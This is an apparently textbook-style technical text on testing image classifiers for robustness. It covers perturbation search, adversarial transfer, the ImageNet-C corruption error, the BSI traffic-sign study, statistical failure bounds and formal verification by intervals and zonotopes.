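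An evaluator who varies only one parameter hardly needs an optimiser. Testing tilts from −10 to +10 degrees in steps of 0.1 takes 201 runs per image, although a failure could still lie between two steps. In *Testing Deep Learning Models*, Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022) used a coarser list of fixed settings, such as rotations of 30, 60 and 90 degrees for handwritten digits, alone and combined with shifts, shears and zooms. Such a list is easy to repeat, but it can't reveal a failure that occurs only at 45 degrees.

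Grids become too large when several parameters vary together. Six parameters at 20 levels each give 64 million combinations per image. Gradients can help with smooth formulas such as exposure, but a program that draws individual raindrops may not provide usable ones. Gradient-free methods need only the network's output. Differential evolution, for example, keeps a group of parameter settings and builds new ones by adding the scaled difference between two settings to a third. A new setting replaces an old one if it makes the network perform worse. For a classifier, the search should minimise the margin rather than count errors, because a falling margin shows progress before the first error appears.

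In *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024) used this method at Siemens on a U-Net, trained to label each pixel in pictures taken from the front of a train as railway track or not. The test images came from RailSem19, a public set of 8,500 pictures. The researchers measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true tracks divided by the area covered by either. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67.

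The search had to pick six of twelve perturbations, put them in order and set their parameters, which gives 665,280 possible chains before parameters are counted. To set the parameter limits, Otte and colleagues varied one parameter at a time and stopped where the average IoU over the dataset had fallen by about 1%. They then sorted the pictures into 30 clusters of similar scenes and searched for one damaging chain per cluster in at most 5,000 iterations. Searching a cluster of 300 pictures took about 20 hours on one graphics processor.

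The average IoU loss ranged from 0.08, in clusters such as yellow fields, to 0.65 for night scenes and tunnels. It was 0.42 for city streets and 0.44 for snowy scenes with a windscreen wiper in view. Blur appeared in the chain for every cluster, usually near the start, while fog appeared in only three. For the snowy scenes with a wiper, the chain was blur, noise, an affine distortion (such as a shift or shear), zoom, rain and padding.

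These losses are far larger than one would expect from the limits on the single parameters, so testing perturbations one at a time would have missed serious weaknesses. DeepTest, an earlier tool for self-driving cars, also combined perturbations, but it searched pairs at random and tried to activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. Otte and colleagues maximised the error itself, which is closer to what an evaluator wants to know. They didn't compare their optimiser with random chains under the same budget, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the optimiser and how much from stacking six perturbations.

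The limits are a bigger weakness. They depend on the network under test, so a fragile network would get narrower limits and an easier test than a sturdy one. Limits averaged over all pictures can be too wide for some of them, and the researchers had to switch off the brightness perturbation in several clusters to avoid trivial failures. They don't report checking whether people could still see the tracks after all six changes. Their formula compares the output for a perturbed picture with the original track position, although a zoom moves the track. This is probably a notation error, but code that followed the formula would count correct answers as errors.

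For the traffic-sign classifier, the search should keep to the ranges and combinations in the specification. It also needs fixed seeds, because otherwise a setting may seem better only because of the random pattern generated with it. Otte and colleagues had this problem with a zoom whose position was random, and solved it by making the position one of the parameters.

### Why examples transfer poorly

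An adversarial example often lies just beyond the point where one network's answer changes, and another network's answer may change somewhere else. Suppose a second two-pixel network has the margin 0.15 + ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(1 − a − b). Its exact limit is also 0.175, but it fails when a gets darker rather than when b gets brighter. The second network's margin is 0.22 at (0.65, 0.58), the input that made the original network fail. Its margin falls to −0.01 when a is darkened to 0.42 and b stays at 0.4.

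Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST with an ordinary network and a larger one trained on adversarial examples:

| FGSM examples made against | Error of the ordinary network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| the ordinary network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| the adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

The ordinary network did much better on the other network's examples than on its own. Mądry and colleagues found a similar gap for their CIFAR-10 network, which was 46% accurate under direct attack and 64% accurate on examples transferred from other networks. A stored file of adversarial examples is therefore likely to overstate the robustness of any network other than the one it was made for, including a retrained version of the same network, so the search has to run again on each new network.

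Transferred examples can still expose failures that a direct search misses. RobustBench lists a network that adds a processing block to an existing network. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when examples made against the existing network were added. The extra block probably made the gradients less useful without removing the underlying weaknesses.

### Robust accuracy on public leaderboards

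RobustBench ranks networks by their best known robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network under the 8/255 limit scored 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. A network with standard training scored 94.78% and 0.0%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading network's robust accuracy was 42.66%.

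Ranking networks by AutoAttack alone can give a different order. A method called MeanSparse reached 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that approximated its unusual processing step when computing gradients then cut the figure to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses only AutoAttack and so still ranks MeanSparse as the most robust. His leading ImageNet result, 62.12% under a limit of 4/255, is also for a MeanSparse network and may be too high for the same reason.

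Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind research. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and 95.76% on unaltered images, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They ran the attack themselves, and the leaderboard did not include their result in April 2026.

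All these figures are upper bounds on the share of test images where the network is both correct and locally robust, since a better search can only lower them. For one CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 32.64% and a formal method has proved a lower bound of 32.24%, so the true figure lies between the two. That network's accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

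## Assembling the test set and scoring a network on it

Fog or blur computed by a fixed rule does not depend on any network, so engineers can make the altered images once, store them, and run every later version of the network on the same files. Adversarial examples, by contrast, come from a search against one particular network.

### Choosing the base inputs

Suppose the engineers want about 1,000 base inputs for the traffic-sign classifier. If they draw signs at random from recorded journeys, the mix will roughly match the mix on the road, but a sign that makes up 0.5% of the total will appear only about five times. They can instead take the same number from every class and weight each class's error rate by how common the sign is on the road. For example, if one sign makes up 90% of all signs and has an error rate of 2%, and another makes up 10% and has an error rate of 20%, the error rate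 on the road is 3.8%, whereas an unweighted average gives 11%.

The base inputs must not overlap with the training data, because a network can memorise a training image, and every perturbed copy of that image may then be easier for it. Splitting video frames at random doesn't prevent this, since neighbouring frames show the same sign from almost the same place. Splitting by physical sign or by route is safer. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 similarly recommends that test data be semantically independent of the training data, as far as practical.

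Comparing files byte by byte finds exact duplicates but misses resized or recompressed ones, so engineers also need to compare the images' contents. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), which examines public collections of brain-tumour scans, measures how much duplicates inflate a score. It scores each network on the official test images, on the same images without duplicates, and on outside images that are not in the training data. A large gap between the first two scores means that duplicates raised the result. A gap near zero does not show that the test set was sound, because a network that gets 99% on both versions has no gap even if half the test images were duplicates.

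### Building and freezing the set

The draft distinguishes three types of dataset:

- A common dataset is a plain collection of examples from one domain, such as 1,000 clear photographs of signs. The test program perturbs them during the assessment.
- Instance-level contrastive data consists of pairs that differ only in the condition under test, such as each photograph and its foggy copy.
- Set-level contrastive data consists of two separate collections, such as 1,000 signs in clear weather and 400 other signs in real fog. They can differ in size and source.

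A stored perturbed test set is instance-level contrastive data. Each perturbed image is paired with its original, so only the perturbation can explain a changed answer. Photographs taken in real fog are more realistic, but if most of them come from motorways, where signs are larger, comparing them with clear-weather photographs mixes the effect of fog with the effect of sign size. Engineers can use the pairs to find which condition causes errors, and the separately collected photographs to check that the artificial condition resembles the real one.

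With the base inputs chosen, the procedure has five steps:

1. Crop, resize and save every base input without a perturbation, and record the network's accuracy on these files.
2. Apply each perturbation at each severity to every base input. Six perturbations at five steps turn 1,000 base inputs into 30,000 images, and selected combinations add more.
3. Record each file's base input, perturbation, parameter values, random seed, code version and expected answer.
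4. Have people check a sample from each condition, with most of the effort at the strongest step, and correct or remove whole conditions that make signs unreadable.
5. Freeze the set by giving it a version number and storing a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file.

Removing images because a network fails on them would bias the score, so the people in step 4 should not see the network's answers. An error found after the freeze should lead to a new version of the set, and the engineers should rerun the older networks on that version too.

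Developers can still adapt a network to a frozen test set. If a team tests forty versions and keeps the best one, it has partly chosen that version for its luck on those images. The team can avoid this by using one part of the set during development and keeping another part closed until the final assessment. It will also need the frozen set after that assessment, because ISO/IEC recommends repeating the statistical checks when a network moves to hardware with different numerical precision. Rounding can change answers near a decision boundary.

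### Fixing the thresholds first

The draft requires evaluators to set a threshold before the assessment. For a test of performance, the threshold is the largest acceptable drop between normal and perturbed conditions. For a targeted test, such as adding typing errors to sentences, it is the largest acceptable share of failed tests. The network counts as robust in that respect if the measured value is below the threshold. ISO/IEC lets evaluators choose the thresholds, but they have to justify them based on the task, the domain, the use and existing good practice. Each part of the domain needs its own threshold, so good results in bright light can't offset bad ones in fog.

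If the developers set no threshold at the start of a project, the draft lets them set one during development, based on a first evaluation. This is a weakness because a team can then choose a threshold that its network already meets. It would be better to derive the threshold from what the rest of the car can tolerate.

The specification should include a minimum accuracy as well as a limit on the drop, because the limit alone can favor a less accurate network. With a limit of three points, a network that falls from 98% to 94% in fog fails, while one that falls from 80% to 78% passes even though it misreads far more signs.

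Other rules also do not specify the numbers. IEEE 3129-2023, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out tests of image-recognition services' robustness to common corruptions and adversarial attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no pass mark. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 15 does not apply directly to the sign classifier.

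### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

ImageNet-C set the pattern for most later perturbed test sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and applied 15 perturbations in four groups:

| Group | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

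Applying each of the 15 perturbations at five severities produces 75 conditions and 3.75 million images. The researchers wanted to measure how networks cope with unfamiliar conditions, so they discourage training on these perturbations and ask anyone who does to say so clearly.

Some perturbations are harder than others, and a plain average would let the hardest ones dominate. The corruption error (CE) adjusts for this by dividing a network's errors by those of a fixed baseline network. For perturbation c, with E as the error rate at severity s:

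CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_baseline(s, c)

Take these invented error rates for fog:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 20% | 25% | 35% | 50% | 60% | 190 |
| Baseline | 40% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 90% | 325 |

The corruption error is 190/325, so the network makes 58.5% as many errors in fog as the baseline. Its average error rate in fog is 38%. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the corruption error over all 15 perturbations, and lower is better.

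Like any average over severities, this ratio doesn't show how the errors are spread across them. A network that gets 38% of images wrong at every severity step also scores 58.5%.

A network can also have a low corruption error simply because it makes few errors on ordinary images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on unperturbed images at every step. If the network here errs on 10% of clear images and the baseline on 30%, the relative corruption error is (190 − 50)/(325 − 150), or 80%. Most of the network's apparent advantage in fog comes from its lower error on clear images.

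The original results show the same effect. The baseline, AlexNet (2012), had an error rate of 43.5% on ordinary ImageNet images. ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9%, or 55% of AlexNet's, but its mean corruption error was 76.7%. On the relative measure, the ResNets were slightly less robust than AlexNet.

Any network can serve as the baseline, but the choice can change the ranking. Suppose network A errs on 20% of blurred images and 40% of noisy ones, while network B errs on 30% and 28%, respectively. If the baseline's error rates are 40% and 80%, A scores 50% and B scores 55%, so A ranks first. If the baseline's error rates are 60% and 50%, A scores 57% and B scores 53%, so B ranks first.

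Scores from test sets with different baselines are therefore not comparable. On *uTHCD-C* (2026), a perturbed set of handwritten Tamil characters, the baseline is VGG16-BN, a later and more accurate network than AlexNet. The best network, ConvNeXt, has a mean corruption error of 75%, which is close to ResNet-50's figure on ImageNet-C but is measured against a more accurate baseline. The results also show that high accuracy on unperturbed characters does not guarantee robustness. MnasNet classifies more than 97% of them correctly, but its mean corruption error is 185%.

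Saxena and colleagues computed the same measure for models that answer questions about images, over all 49 of their image changes. Qwen3-VL-30B did best on MMBench, with 62.9% of the reference model's errors, and InternVL3.5-14B did best on MMMU-Pro, with 85.0%. The models ranked differently when they divided each drop by the benefit of seeing the image. An evaluator who reports only one of these measures should say why it suits the decision.

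### Overlap between training and test perturbations

Developers often use data augmentation, which alters training images at random, to make a network more robust. ImageNet-C's rule is to leave the exact test perturbations out of training, but a network trained this way may still have learned from something very similar. For example, several shifted copies of a photograph laid over each other look much like motion blur.

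Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how test error varies with the similarity between training changes and test perturbations. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine simple image changes. For each combination, they used the last hidden layer of a separate network to measure the distance from each test perturbation to the nearest training change. For 12 of the 15 perturbations, error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Only a small share of the training images needed to be similar to the test perturbation. When they mixed impulse noise with motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost no training image contained it.

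They then built a second test set for ImageNet. From 30 new perturbations, they chose the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C and set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with standard training made about as many errors as before. These are the average error rates:

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
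| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new set. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered it by 17.1 points on ImageNet-C and 9.4 on the new set, so some of its improvement generalized. Five other networks, whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent decline, so the new set is probably not simply harder.

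Even on the new set, scores depend on which perturbations are included. When two of the ten are removed, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian score almost the same as standard training. An average over 10 or 15 perturbations covers only a very small sample of the ways a picture can change.

Networks trained on images from the web raise a similar problem, because many of those images are already blurred, noisy or compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60% as the severity increased, and many of the models had similar scores. They then made six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding the picture from small tiles of other photographs. The same models' scores differed much more on these distortions.

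The researchers take this as evidence that web-trained models have already seen most of what ImageNet-C contains. The larger differences alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers tuned the strongest distortion level until either people or a standard network could only guess. Better evidence comes from a direct comparison of image features, in which ImageNet-C is closer than the new distortions to LAION, a large collection of web images.

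Nineteen people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, and the best model matched or beat the best person on most of the strange distortions.

Training a network directly on a test set's distortions can greatly raise its score. To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, Li and colleagues trained one model further on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its average accuracy on distorted images rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. A developer who did the same without saying so would appear to have made a network much more robust.

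A high rank on ImageNet-C is therefore harder to interpret than it was in 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best robustness on this set among the vision models it compares, but its training images also come from the web. Exposure to web images doesn't seem to have made models robust, either. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. It found that the models were generally not robust to nine kinds of common edit, including compression and brightness changes, and that these edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers that used the numbers.

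It still makes sense to train the sign classifier on motion blur, because the car's camera will produce it. A good score on blur then supports a claim about robustness to blur, but it is little evidence of robustness to conditions outside the specification. To learn about those, engineers can keep a few whole perturbation types out of training and development, as they do with test images. Mintun and colleagues recommend this kind of split, but they consider the four extra perturbations that ImageNet-C provides for development too similar to the main 15 to work well.

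### The BSI study of traffic-sign classifiers

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) helped test two traffic sign classifiers in this way. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images in 43 classes. One network was pretrained on ImageNet and classified 99.0% of the unperturbed test images correctly. The other was smaller, trained only on traffic signs, and classified 97.4% correctly.

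The robustness score is stricter than average accuracy. An image counts as robust only if the tests find no setting within the allowed range that makes the network err. If a network reads a sign correctly at 30 tested angles and wrongly at one, its accuracy on that sign is 97%, but the sign counts as non-robust. The score covers only images that the network gets right before any change, so two networks' scores can be based on slightly different sets of images.

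Both networks scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation, brightness and hue. Training may partly explain this, because the researchers had randomly rotated the training images by up to 15 degrees and varied their colours. Changes to individual pixels were more harmful. When a few pixels could change by any amount, more than a third of the images were non-robust for the smaller network. When all pixels could change slightly, about half the images remained robust for the smaller network, but almost none did for the larger one, even though it had better ordinary accuracy.

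Perturbations designed for the task revealed more weaknesses. Brightening the whole picture did little damage, but both networks became much more fragile when some parts could get lighter and others darker, as with shadows and reflections. Stickers, which are common on signs in cities, led to very low scores. Looking through the failed images also helped the researchers find shared causes of failure, such as direct sunlight.

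Combining two perturbations usually lowered the scores further. In one case, 94.7% of images were robust to shifting and 93.0% to scaling, but only 85.5% to both together. If the two kinds of failure were independent, 88.1% would have been robust to both. Berghoff and colleagues trained their networks with limited resources and expect networks in real cars to do better. The scores are therefore a poor guide to today's vehicles, but the list of tests that a standard set would have missed is still useful.

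### Predicting the results of combinations

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Three perturbations with six levels each, where level 0 means the perturbation is absent, give 6³ = 216 tests. One of them has no perturbation, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three.

If the perturbations acted independently, an evaluator could multiply. Suppose a network gets 90% of images right under blur, 80% under darkness and 70% under noise. Independence would predict 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, for all three together. The BSI result shows that this can be too optimistic, so Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, instead train a second model to learn how the perturbations interact. Their method works as follows:

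1. Run the 91 tests with no more than two perturbations and record whether the network is right on each image.
2. Train a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict the chance of a right answer from the three severity levels.
3. Use the forest to predict the 125 tests with three perturbations.

Skipping these 125 tests saves 58% of the work. Stopping a test early once its results settle saves more, and brought the total saving to between 62% and 83% on four of the five tasks. The tasks included German traffic signs with darkening, video errors and blur.

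Arif and colleagues put the error for groups of tests at under 7%, but the largest error they report is 10.9 percentage points, for the group where all three perturbations are at level 3 or higher. That is the group for which a safety engineer most needs a reliable figure. More than 90% of the predictions for single tests were within 10 points of the true value, but 91 of the 216 tests were in the forest's training data. The predictions for up to 21 of the 125 unseen tests, or one in six, could have been off by more than 10 points.

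Predictions are still a good way to decide what to run. For the sign specification, the engineers could train a forest on 406 tests with up to two perturbations, use it to rank all 46,656 combinations, and then run in full the realistic ones with the worst predicted results. Arif and colleagues tried only three and four perturbations at a time, so the predictions for five and six would need checking. They also found that adding a modest number of three-way tests to the training data improved the predictions.

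The forest can predict accuracy for images that nobody can recognise. The researchers tried to filter these out with a score for how much a group of images differs from the originals, but images with the same score could be recognisable or not, so people still have to look at the combinations that matter.

### How many tests are enough

A well-built test set can still be too small to support a claim about a network's failure rate. Suppose a network passes all 300 of a set's independent tests. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 4.9%. An evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 tests and a bound of one in a million needs about three million.

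One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three failures raise it to about 2.6%. An evaluator who wants to claim a failure rate below 1% with one failure needs 473 tests. They should choose the number of tests beforehand, because adding tests until the result looks good makes the stated confidence false.

The tests also have to be independent, and ten foggy copies of one photograph are not, since a network that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify the others. If all ten copies of each photograph pass or fail together, 300 images made from 30 photographs count as only 30 tests, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. For this purpose, 300 photographs with one random perturbation each are much better than 30 photographs with ten each.

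An evaluator who makes many separate claims needs more tests for each one. With 30 independent claims at 95% confidence, one for each combination of perturbation and severity, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 79%. To keep that chance below 5%, the evaluator needs about 637 tests without a failure for each combination to support a 1% bound on its failure rate.

The result also holds only for the distribution from which the tests were drawn. If the engineers drew all five fog levels equally often, the 1% bound applies to that mixture, not to rain or to a winter in which most fog is at level 5. The ISO/IEC draft lets evaluators use an estimated failure probability as the criterion, and again requires them to fix the critical value in advance.

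An average failure rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed. One network might fail on 1% of the foggy versions of every sign, and another on every foggy version of 1% of the signs. Both have a failure rate of 1%, but drivers using the second network will encounter an error every time they pass one of those signs in fog.

Probabilistic robustness separates these cases by testing whether the share of failing versions of each base input stays below a chosen limit. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that sampling can establish this only with some probability, and that a probability about a probability is hard to interpret. They propose a single measure based on hypothesis testing instead. Their objection is fair for an overall score, but engineers looking for dangerous signs still need the results for each base input.

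Random tests can miss a small failing area even when the statistics are correct. In the two-pixel network at a limit of 0.18, where about 0.8% of the square fails, 300 random points would all pass about 9% of the time. The evaluator would then correctly report a failure rate below 1% without having found the failing corner.

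## Bounding a network's outputs by abstract interpretation

At a limit of 0.1, the two-pixel network's square contains no failing inputs. Abstract interpretation can prove this, because it runs the network on a description of the whole square instead of on single points.

### Shapes, transformers and soundness

The method comes from the analysis of ordinary software. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented it as a common framework for program-analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated. An analyser runs the program on a shape that represents a set of values. An abstract domain is a family of such shapes, and an abstract transformer is the rule that computes the shape that results from one operation.

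Intervals are the simplest domain. The smallest interval that contains the values 0.1 and 0.4 is [0.1, 0.4], which also contains 0.2 and 0.3. Replacing a set with a shape can therefore add values, but it never removes one. Similarly, a transformer can add values, but it must keep every value that the operation can produce from the input shape. A transformer F for an operation f is sound if f(x) is in γ(F(A)) for every x in γ(A), where γ(A) is the set of values that a shape A stands for.

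If every transformer is sound, so is the whole analysis. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose a shape A₀ that contains the whole input region, and take any input x in the region. Then x is in γ(A₀).
2. Let A₁ = F₁(A₀) be the shape after the first operation. F₁ is sound, so f₁(x) is in γ(A₁).
3. Let A₂ = F₂(A₁). F₂ is sound, so f₂(f₁(x)) is in γ(A₂).
4. Repeat this for every remaining operation. The network's output for x is then in the final shape.

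Because x could be any input in the region, the final shape contains the network's output for every input there. If every value in the final shape has a positive margin, the network is locally robust. This argument holds for any number of inputs in the region and any number of layers in the network. It also lets a developer check the transformers one at a time.

If the final shape contains a negative margin, the result is undecided, because the shape can include margins that no input produces. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe this incompleteness as inherent in the method, since it approximates to gain speed. Aircraft makers still use Astrée, an abstract-interpretation tool, to check C programs of up to a few million lines for errors such as invalid memory access, with very few false alarms.

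Feedforward networks are in one respect easier to analyse than such programs, because they have no loops and the analyser needs only one pass through the layers. A program may repeat a loop an unknown number of times, so an analyser needs special methods to reach a result that covers every repetition.

A probabilistic version of abstract interpretation gives up soundness. In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) propagate a probability distribution through the network and describe the result as an average case, whereas the classical method covers the worst case. Their version can estimate how often a network errs, but it can't prove local robustness.

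### From programs to networks

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella applied these ideas to a network with three hidden neurons. The network predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's hand from the angles of six joints. That coordinate lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres in all 141 training examples, and they wanted to know whether the network could ever predict a position outside that range.

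Each hidden neuron used the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Pulina and Tacchella replaced the curve with a row of boxes of width p. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, which it reaches at x = 0, so the curve rises by at most p/4 within each box, and a box of that height can cover all its values there.

A solver then searched the simplified network for an output outside the limits. If it found one, the program ran the real network on the corresponding input. If the real network stayed within the limits, the alarm was false, so the program narrowed the boxes and tried again. The researchers used this method to prove that the output always stays within ±0.575 metres and to find an input that takes it beyond ±0.55 metres. The network's average error was only about 0.024 metres, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal such outputs.

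Checking one pair of limits took much longer with narrower boxes: 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. Starting with a rough description and refining it only when necessary was much faster.

AI2, which Gehr and colleagues presented in 2018, applied abstract interpretation to much larger networks, including the convolutional networks common in image recognition. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, so its outputs are still weighted sums of its inputs. AI2 gives convolutional layers, ReLU and max pooling (which keeps the largest of several values) their own abstract transformers. An engineer can then choose the domain, such as intervals or zonotopes, which are more detailed shapes.

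### Intervals

The two-pixel network has the margin m = 0.15 + ReLU(g) − ReLU(h), where g = a − b and h = a + b − 1. Each pixel can change by up to 0.1 from the base input a = 0.6, b = 0.4.

The interval transformer for a weighted sum finds the lowest result by taking the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. It finds the highest result by taking the opposite ends. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so its transformer applies ReLU to both ends.

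| Quantity | Calculation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 ± 0.1 | [0.5, 0.7] |
| b | 0.4 ± 0.1 | [0.3, 0.5] |
| g = a − b | 0.5 − 0.5 to 0.7 − 0.3 | [0, 0.4] |
| h = a + b − 1 | 0.5 + 0.3 − 1 to 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| ReLU(g) | ReLU of both ends | [0, 0.4] |
| ReLU(h) | ReLU of both ends | [0, 0.2] |
| m | 0.15 + 0 − 0.2 to 0.15 + 0.4 − 0 | [−0.05, 0.55] |

The lower bound on the margin is −0.05, so intervals prove nothing here, although the true minimum is 0.15.

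Every interval in the table is exact except the last, because the final subtraction introduces the loss of 0.2. ReLU(g) reaches its minimum of 0 only at a = 0.5, b = 0.5, while ReLU(h) reaches its maximum of 0.2 only at a = 0.7, b = 0.5. The interval calculation combines these two values even though a can't be both 0.5 and 0.7 in the same image. Intervals don't include information about which inputs produced their endpoints. Even for x − x with x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] rather than 0.

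### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. Values that share a symbol vary together, so the zonotope captures the dependence between them. The possible combinations of values form a shape with straight sides that is symmetric about its centre.

Zhang and Wiklicky repeat an example from AI2 that shows the benefit of keeping the symbols. If x = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ and y = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃, then x is in [0, 2] and y is in [1, 3], so intervals put 2x − y in [−3, 3]. With the symbols kept, 2x − y = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which is in the narrower range [−2, 2] because half of the ε₁ term cancels.

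Weighted sums are exact in this domain because a weighted sum of such expressions has the same form. ReLU is also exact when the range [l, u] of its input doesn't cross zero, since it leaves the input unchanged if l ≥ 0 and outputs 0 if u ≤ 0. If l < 0 < u, the graph of ReLU has a corner within the range, and a zonotope can't represent it exactly.

AI2 handled this by cutting the zonotope into a positive and a negative part, applying ReLU to each, and enclosing both results in a new zonotope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, criticised this in 2018 as slow and imprecise. Their tool, DeepZ, instead covers the graph with a sloping band, λx plus some range of constants. The best slope follows from how far ReLU(x) rises above λx:

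- For x between l and 0, ReLU(x) − λx equals −λx, which is largest at x = l, where it is −λl.
- For x between 0 and u, it equals (1 − λ)x, which is largest at x = u, where it is (1 − λ)u.
- At x = 0 it is zero, its smallest value.

The band therefore has to be as high as the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. The first rises with λ and the second falls, so the height is smallest where they are equal. That gives λ = u/(u − l) and a height of −ul/(u − l). Half of this height, μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), becomes both a shift of the centre and the coefficient of a new noise symbol:

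ReLU(x) ≈ λx + μ + με_new

The approximation is sound because, for every x in the range, some value of the new symbol gives exactly ReLU(x).

For the two-pixel network, the calculation runs as follows:

1. a = 0.6 + 0.1ε₁ and b = 0.4 + 0.1ε₂.
2. g = 0.2 + 0.1ε₁ − 0.1ε₂, with a range of [0, 0.4]. ReLU leaves g unchanged.
3. h = 0.1ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, with a range of [−0.2, 0.2]. The DeepZ rule gives λ = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and μ = 0.04/0.8 = 0.05.
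4. ReLU(h) becomes 0.5h + 0.05 + 0.05ε₃, or 0.05 + 0.05ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ + 0.05ε₃.
5. m = 0.15 + g − ReLU(h) = 0.3 + 0.05ε₁ − 0.15ε₂ − 0.05ε₃.

The smallest possible value of m is 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.05. It is positive, so the network is locally robust at 0.1.

The remaining gap of 0.1 to the true minimum comes entirely from step 4. The lowest value of m occurs at ε₁ = −1, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 1, where a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and h = 0. The true ReLU(h) is 0 there, but the band allows 0.1. The band also allows values of ReLU(h) down to −0.1, although a ReLU cannot output a negative number. For ReLU(h) alone, the zonotope is looser than the interval [0, 0.2], but it is more useful in the subtraction that follows.

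The choice of ReLU rule can decide whether a proof succeeds. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, whose margin simplifies to 4.2 − 2ReLU(x − 3y + 1) − 0.1(3y + 1). Intervals fail to prove that the margin is positive because they give a lower bound of −0.2. A single zonotope that encloses both parts of the ReLU, as in AI2, also fails, because it includes a point where the two classes have equal scores. The researchers show that the proof succeeds with a separate zonotope for each part.

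The DeepZ rule proves the property with only one. The input to ReLU is in [−2, 2], so the top of the band is 0.5(x − 3y + 1) + 1. Substituting this into the margin gives a lower bound of 1.1 − x + 2.7y, which is at least 0.1. This value happens to be the margin's exact minimum, reached at x = 1, y = 0.

### Linear bounds traced back to the input

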